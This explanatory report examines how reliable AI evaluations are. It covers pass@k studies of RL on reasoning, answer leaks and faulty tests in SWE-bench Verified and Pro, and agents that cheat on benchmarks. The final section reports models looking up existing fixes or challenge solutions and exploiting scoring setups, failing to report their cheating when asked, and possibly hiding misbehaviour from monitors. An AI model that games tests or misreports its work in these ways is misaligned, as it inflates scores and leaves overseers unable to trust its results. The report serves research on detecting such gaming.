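Neither side in that disagreement knew exactly what its base models had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training small models from scratch. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. The researchers then used GRPO to train the models further on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if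 every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The reported gains reach 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when earlier training hasn't covered a task well and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can solve.

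This could reconcile the two sides, since most models have seen plenty of school and competition mathematics. But the base model's pass@128 on the familiar problems was already close to its maximum, so it had little room to rise whatever the model learned. The new ability consisted of joining known operations into longer chains. When the researchers moved the problems to a new setting, reinforcement learning failed if the model had seen almost no examples of that setting before, but worked if such examples made up 1% of its earlier training data. Supporters of the elicitation view could call the new ability a recombination of existing skills, although much of human mathematics also recombines existing skills.

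In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the obstacle in larger models. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, the student model learned to imitate the solutions, and GRPO then continued on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times with each of five models.

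Cai and colleagues report that average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In their tests, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 tries.

There are several reasons to discount these figures:

- The method includes distillation, which Yue and colleagues agree can add ability. Cai and colleagues compare their models only with the base models and ordinary RLVR, so the part due to the teacher is unknown.
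- Some starting scores look too low. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one try, although the much smaller R1-Distill averaged 28.7% in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The larger model's answers may have been cut off or badly formatted.
- The paper's numbers don't always agree. It counts 86 unsolved problems for the base version of one Qwen model, but that model's pass@256 scores imply 53. Another model's accuracy on MATH-500 after training is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.
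- Failing 256 times doesn't make a problem impossible. A model with a 1% success rate would do so about 8% of the time, so another 256 tries by the base models would probably have solved some of the 538. By the paper's own counts, the trained models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

The effect of ordinary RLVR also varies more across models than its average suggests. It lowered Llama's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18.2 points but raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, and on two of them the gain was larger than with the curriculum.

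### Evidence from inside the models

Two groups looked for changes in the models' internal activity. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained a single SAE on data from before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

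In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that training strengthened most were related to line breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of new steps. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under a grader that required a particular answer format. When Du and colleagues artificially strengthened those features in the model without training it, accuracy reached 19.2%. Accuracy changed much less under a grader that accepted any format, so most of the early gain was in presentation. After another 2,000 training steps, though, accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like a real improvement in reasoning.

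Du and colleagues then took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. Given 64 tries, the base model solved all 29. However, they had selected the problems using only one attempt at temperature 0, and with ordinary sampling the base model solved them 23.5% of the time. The result shows that a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. To test whether reinforcement learning creates ability, they would have needed problems that the base model failed hundreds of times.

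Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of training. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256, measured on 128 problems, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems that could easily be due to chance. They also planted arithmetic mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model's internal representation of a mistake had hardly changed.

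This result does not fully support the paper's title. The earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of training, so there is no measurement from before reinforcement learning. A model could also learn a new way to solve problems without getting better at representing one kind of arithmetic mistake.

### Whether reliability is an ability

Training may add something important even if it doesn't let a model solve any new problems in 256 tries, because a user who receives 256 answers needs a way to find the right one. Tests can do this for a computer program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof, but most work has no such check. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

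Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Someone sampling 256 answers before and after training would probably conclude that training had created the ability to do the task, when it had only made each step more reliable.

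The line between eliciting an ability and creating one therefore depends on the number of tries, *k*. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. They chose limits such as 128 and 1,024 because those are feasible to run. That is a reasonable choice, but no value of *k* marks the point where an ability begins.

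A benchmark can show which of two models solves more of a given set of problems in *k* tries under given settings. A single valid solution from the base model also refutes the claim that it never solves that problem. But a benchmark can't show that the base model lacks an ability, since the next try might succeed, or determine whether a rise in success rate from 1% to 90% counts as a new ability. The controlled study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to answering whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability, because they knew what their models had learned. Nobody outside the company that developed a frontier model knows this about it.

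### The five questions

Developers claimed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made models better at reasoning. Many people took this to mean that the models had learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues claimed that current RLVR methods do not teach models to solve such problems. Researchers tested these claims by sampling hundreds of answers per problem, reading the reasoning steps, searching the base model's answers, training models from scratch and examining the models' internal activity.

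Anyone with a suitable GPU can run the sampling check on open models. At the speed and price used earlier for small models, sampling 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from both a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version would cost roughly $160. But the check requires the base model as well as the trained one, and frontier companies rarely let outsiders use their base models.

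Yue and colleagues published their study in April 2025. DeepSeek had reported a similar pattern in a smaller study in 2024, in the paper that introduced GRPO. The central comparison contained no incorrect scores, but researchers still disagreed about how to interpret it in October 2026.

Reinforcement learning improved single-try accuracy in these experiments, nearly doubling one model's score on AIME. There is much weaker evidence that it created new ability on familiar mathematics, where base models usually catch up when given more tries. The evidence is stronger on tasks that earlier training hardly covered, although the clearest results come from very small models on artificial problems.

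## Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Marking a bug fix is harder than marking a mathematics answer, because a bug can have many correct fixes. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark for fixing bugs, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Some of the answers had appeared in models' training data, and some of the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

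### How a task works

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an *issue*. Another programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a *patch*, in a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* either merge the patch into the code or ask for revisions.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the original patch, and writes its own patch. The harness then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set comes with the original pull request and should pass only once the bug is fixed. The other set checks that everything that worked before still works. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

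OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example of a good task from SymPy, a mathematics library. A function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any working fix will pass.

In a much worse task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user opened an issue to say that a function ignored one of its settings and to ask whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of a warning they agreed on later. The issue doesn't mention a warning, so a model could pass only by guessing or remembering the wording.

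### The 2024 screening

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had faults like this. OpenAI and the benchmark's designers had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a correct solution. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

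GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI published all the developers' ratings. It also warned that models trained on web text had probably seen the tasks, which all came from public code and were not screened for prior exposure.

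Ten months later, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the benchmark on behalf of Epoch AI. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. They rated the risk of contamination as high, partly because nearly half the tasks came from one popular project, the web framework Django. About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer under an hour to fix.

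### The February 2026 audit

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, so it audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

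OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, which works out at 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them.
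- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests should be common. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied the figure to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The 362 that OpenAI left out may also have faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can be passed. Even 16.4% is well above the estimate by Brand and Denain, who thought their own standard was strict.

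If the 82 faulty problems can't be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can score at most 83.6%. Such a model would have to solve about 97% of the other problems to reach 80.9%, the best score at the time. The leading model may therefore have passed some of the faulty ones too. That wouldn't prove that it had memorised answers. OpenAI calls the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and a model may guess the name that a test requires from the project's conventions.

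### Evidence of leaked answers

OpenAI first noticed the leak in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` setting that the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

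To look for leaks in other models, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each response revealed. In the cases it rated as strong evidence, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the published examples.

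The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model reproduced details of the issue and the fix when given only the task's identification number. The Claude example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from any older copy of the code without seeing the fix.

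OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, and the examples support that. It also concluded that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming ability. This second conclusion is much harder to support, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points of each model's score came from memorization.

### How the two faults interact

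Leaked answers raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the errors can partly cancel. Suppose a model can fix 70 of 100 bugs, but the tests reject 10 of its correct fixes. It has also memorized fixes for eight bugs it couldn't otherwise solve. It scores 68, close to the true 70, although 18 of the results are wrong.

Now suppose that a newer model is no better at programming but was trained on more of each project's later code. It has memorized the names that the tests require in six of the 10 tasks with unfair tests, so its score rises to 74. Leaks therefore raise scores more when tests are strict, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass tests that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI reports some evidence that this happened, since models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

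Tests can also be too lenient. Researchers who generated extra tests for SWE-bench in 2025 found 345 faulty patches that had passed the original tests. Marking these patches as failures changed 11 positions on the Verified leaderboard.

### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The public set covers 11 of the projects, a second set stays hidden, and a third uses private code from start-up companies.

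Scale chose projects with *copyleft* licences for the public and hidden sets. These licences generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code too. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* argues that this makes AI companies unlikely to have trained on the projects. The code is still on the public web, so the argument depends on companies being careful to exclude it. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on Pro in February 2026, it found fewer and less serious leaks than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

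Scale also had people rewrite each task's description, list its requirements and check its tests. When Pro came out in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. Eight months later the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 23.3% came from an evaluation in which every model used the same harness. OpenAI doesn't say which harness produced the 80.3%, so better software around the model may account for part of the rise.

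For the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task, ran its tests and reported to a researcher, who judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

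The 30% estimate for Pro covers the whole public set, whereas the 59.4% for Verified does not. Across all of Verified, the share of known faults was 16.4%, so Pro's share is nearly twice as high. The audits used different methods, though, and either could have missed faults that its first selection step didn't catch.

The best score is also higher than the audit would suggest. Of the 200 tasks that the researcher judged broken, about 30 had tests that were too lenient, which a model can pass easily. The other 170 or so had unfair tests or misleading instructions. A model that solved every task except these would score 76.7%. To reach 80.3%, the leading model must have passed at least 26 of the 170, by working out what the tests required, guessing it or remembering it.

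Others had found problems with Pro before OpenAI withdrew its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied answers from the projects' change records. A contributor to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, said they had checked the entire set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. They had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

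### How much the harness matters

The harness can change a coding score by more than a new model does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses on Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Brand and Denain had already collected some large differences between earlier models' scores:

| Model | Score in one harness | Score in another |
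|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% |

A coding harness gives the model tools for searching, reading and editing files. Some models often misuse unfamiliar tools, and then fail the task even if they could have fixed the bug. Some harnesses also have the model write several patches and submit the best one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness in February 2026.

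Leaving out tasks matters much less. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. For one model, leaving out those 16 would have changed the score by 0.1 points.

Evaluators can give every model the same harness, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. That makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate the ability of a model that works best with its developer's own tools. Testing each model in its developer's product shows what customers can get, but then nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the harness. The six-point gain that prompted OpenAI's first audit is smaller than either difference Epoch AI measured.

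### IQuest-Coder

A faulty test setup can also leak the answers. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench and attracted a lot of attention in its first few days. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that a developer posting as Xeophon then found a mistake in the test setup. Git, which records changes to code, keeps a project's full history, and IQuest's developers had left in the changes made after each issue. The model looked up the original fixes in that history.

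IQuest-Coder remained competitive without the leaked fixes, with a corrected score of 76.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, and Kimi K2, a much larger model, scored 69.2%.

A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the company had published records of its test runs, which let outsiders see what the model had done, and took this openness as a sign of an honest mistake. Epoch AI avoids the problem by deleting all repository history after the date of the issue. Other agents have exploited their tests in ways that are harder to prevent.

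### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even a patch that passes fair tests may be of little use to the project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The patches typically lacked proper tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task.

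That study was small, and METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, which shows how much such judgements vary.

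METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as its baseline, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would accept 34% of its patches. By this measure, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjustment is fair only if maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

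The maintainers rejected many patches for their style or code quality, but rejected some because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. METR also converted the results into a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and eight minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short.

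METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

It is less clear whether useful ability grew more slowly than test scores. METR estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference was smaller when METR included only the leading models. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on the same data, questions whether the merge rates show much improvement. Five models are too few to settle this, although the share of patches that maintainers would merge rose sharply between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

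The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 reached 51.8% on the easier part of FrontierCode, a benchmark that also checks whether patches meet maintainers' standards. The tasks differ, so this result doesn't measure progress since the study, but it suggests that the gap had not closed by June 2026.

METR's study also provides a small check on OpenAI's first audit. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't contradict the audit, because OpenAI had deliberately chosen problems that a strong model often failed and asked whether their tests could reject a good fix. METR's sample wasn't random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of such issues of almost 20%.

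### The five questions

AI companies cited scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as evidence that their models were getting better at software engineering. OpenAI presented Verified as a more reliable test, and Scale described Pro as resistant to contamination and said people had checked every task. Engineers tested these claims by reading the tasks and tests, OpenAI by questioning models about the original fixes, Epoch AI by switching harnesses, and maintainers by judging the models' patches.

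Outsiders could do much of this checking, because the tasks and tests were public. Brand and Denain reviewed 40 tasks by hand, and anyone who pays for access to a model can ask it to recite a fix. The full audits took far more work, with at least 828 individual reviews by engineers for Verified and 1,430 for Pro. Only the developers could search their training data. Outsiders also can't normally read a model's full reasoning, which is where GPT-5.2 recalled the Django setting.

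OpenAI audited one benchmark that it had helped create and another that it had recommended, while its own models competed on both. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since leaked answers can inflate its rivals' scores. However, some of OpenAI's strongest evidence concerned its own model. A more serious problem is that OpenAI published its 2026 findings without the verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. In 2024 it had released all its reviewers' ratings. Without the 2026 verdicts, nobody else can recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

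OpenAI warned of contamination on the day it released Verified, but took 18 months to abandon it. It withdrew its recommendation of Pro ten months after that benchmark was published. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged signs of memorisation in footnotes to their 2026 model announcements but kept reporting the scores. Outsiders caught IQuest-Coder's mistake within days because the developer had published its test records.

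Some of the progress was real, since maintainers accepted more patches from newer models. On METR's adjusted measure, models from 2024 and 2025 succeeded about half as often as the tests recorded. Nobody has published a corrected figure for the rise in SWE-bench Pro scores from 23.3% to 80.3%.

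## AI agents that cheat on the tests that measure them

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates of its ability from one set of runs. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

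*Test cheating* means getting a passing score without doing the task the evaluators want to measure. It happens during the test, so it can inflate a score even if no questions or answers leaked into the training data.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that a 50% time horizon is measured in human working time, not how long the model can keep working.

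To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight.

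A few disputed results on the longest tasks can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at eight hours, so that is the horizon. If the evaluators accept some disputed runs and the success rate on 16-hour tasks rises to 60%, the horizon becomes 28 hours. At 75% it exceeds 3,000 hours, because the model now does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, and the curve doesn't drop to 50% until far beyond the longest task.

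### Three results from the same runs

| How METR counted cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is so uncertain because discarding runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks for a strong model.

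METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate of the length of task the model can complete is about a day and a half of work if all the cheating counts as failure, and nearly seven weeks if it all counts as success. The first figure is probably too low and the second too high, because the model would presumably have completed some of those tasks and failed others if it had attempted them honestly.

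METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable judgement, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

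### Dreadnode's audit

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating raises models' scores on cybersecurity tests. They tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from past hacking competitions. A model passes a challenge by finding a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating, the standard one told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the severe one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

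The researchers audited all 1,518 runs. They then excluded 23 runs by xAI's Grok 4.20, most of which had stopped without doing anything.

| Prompt | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Passes without cheating, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline prompt, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues work for Dreadnode, a security vendor whose software ran the tests and which would benefit if customers stopped trusting unaudited scores.

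The honest success rate rose by about ten percentage points when the prompt forbade cheating, or nine if Grok 4.20 is excluded from both figures. With this many runs, chance alone would typically change the overall rate by about two points. The models could therefore have solved many of the challenges on which they cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges under the baseline prompt, eight of them honestly, and 20 under the standard prompt, all honestly. GPT-5.4's honest passes rose from two to nine.

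Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's baseline score fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were honest. That count is correct for those runs, but it greatly understates what the model could do. Across all the models, the true honest success rate was probably closer to 36% than to 26%. Even 36% may overstate their skill, since the challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and the models may remember published solutions from their training data.

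### Why earlier audits found so little

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found much less cheating on Cybench. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that cheating had produced a successful solution in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench records, which they described as a lower bound. These were four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's older o3. In April 2026 another group, whose results Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

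CAISI calculated its rate over all runs, while the 3.4% and Dreadnode's 37.1% are shares of successful runs only. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all baseline runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Several differences between the studies help explain the gap. Dreadnode tested newer models, gave them web search tools and, under the baseline prompt, set no rules against using them to find the answer. It also defined cheating more broadly. If an agent searched for a challenge's solution, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge itself, Dreadnode would count the pass as cheated. CAISI counted only runs in which cheating led to the solution, and noted that attempts were much more common. The share of Dreadnode's passes that depended on cheating was therefore probably smaller than the 37.1% it reported.

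Britain's AI Security Institute also found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Its tasks have clear rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's audit, the same model tried to cheat in 56.5% of runs under the baseline prompt, 30.4% under the standard one and 8.7% under the severe one. Because the rate varies this much, evaluators can't measure it once and subtract it from a model's later scores.

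### The claim about Opus 4.8

AInauten News' *AI Benchmarks* (July 2026) reported in its headline that the performance of Opus 4.8 "falls 14% without internet access". It summarised an article on the website Geeky Gadgets, which in turn summarised an explainer by Better Stack. The number appears to come from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and its own coding model.

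Jain reports that Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a relative drop of about 16%, when Cursor blocked most internet access and removed each project's record of later changes. The headline left out the removal of those records.

Cursor had an AI auditor read all 731 of the model's runs, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the existing fix. If the model had been unable to fix any of those bugs without looking up the answer, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could evidently fix most of them, though it may have remembered some fixes from training.

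The 14.1-point drop is only a rough measure of how much cheating had added to the score. Blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult, and some of the lost passes may come from tasks whose faulty tests reject every fix except the original.

The restrictions had a larger effect on the apparent progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% at its highest setting and the older Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. Under Cursor's restrictions, they scored 82.0% and 76.1%. The newer model's lead shrank by about 60%, from about 15 points to about 6.

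Cursor competes with the developers of the models it tested, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, losing 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's models generally lost less.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more often than older ones. The results support this for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, but they don't establish a general rule. AISI and Dreadnode both found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in cybersecurity.

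### Tests that an agent can pass without solving anything

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent solved none of the tasks in eight well-known agent benchmarks, yet scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer.

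The experiment shows that an agent can score high on these benchmarks without doing the work. Any given published score may still be valid, because the model behind it may never have used the weaknesses that the Berkeley agent was built to exploit. Only the model's transcripts, the records of each message and action during a run, could show whether it did.

Models cheat on some tests much more than others. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some of the research engineering tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked.

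Better protection of the test environment reduced cheating by 87.7% in a study of 13 models cited by Kouremetis and colleagues. The newest Claude models in that study never cheated, although Anthropic's models had the highest cheating rate of any provider under Dreadnode's baseline prompt. The 13-model study gave the models no internet access, which may explain much of the difference.

### What it costs to read the transcripts

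A computer can check a Cybench answer almost instantly by comparing two strings of text. But to find out whether the agent cheated, someone has to examine how it got the answer. Dreadnode's runs contained about 168,000 messages. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 470 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks.

Deciding whether an agent cheated would still take judgement even if people read the transcripts more slowly. An agent can look up a general technique as part of ordinary research, but looking up the solution to the challenge is cheating, and a long transcript may contain searches that could be either. In the terms Bowkis and colleagues use for research tasks, a crisp check of the answer becomes partly fuzzy.

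CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using several AI reviewers because there were too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer received a list of known kinds of cheating and rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked the successful cases, but the AI reviewers could still have missed others. Checking only a sample by hand takes less work, but CAISI warns that it may miss cheating that is rare.

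Dreadnode's AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had 111. The researchers therefore added a program that searched for suspicious patterns. The judge reconsidered cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models under test and had the second-lowest cheating rate. The judge found plenty of cheating by other Claude models, so this result doesn't prove bias, but the researchers had not independently measured the judge's accuracy beforehand.

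Asking the model whether it cheated takes less work but isn't very effective. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. METR could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but still worries that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from monitors.

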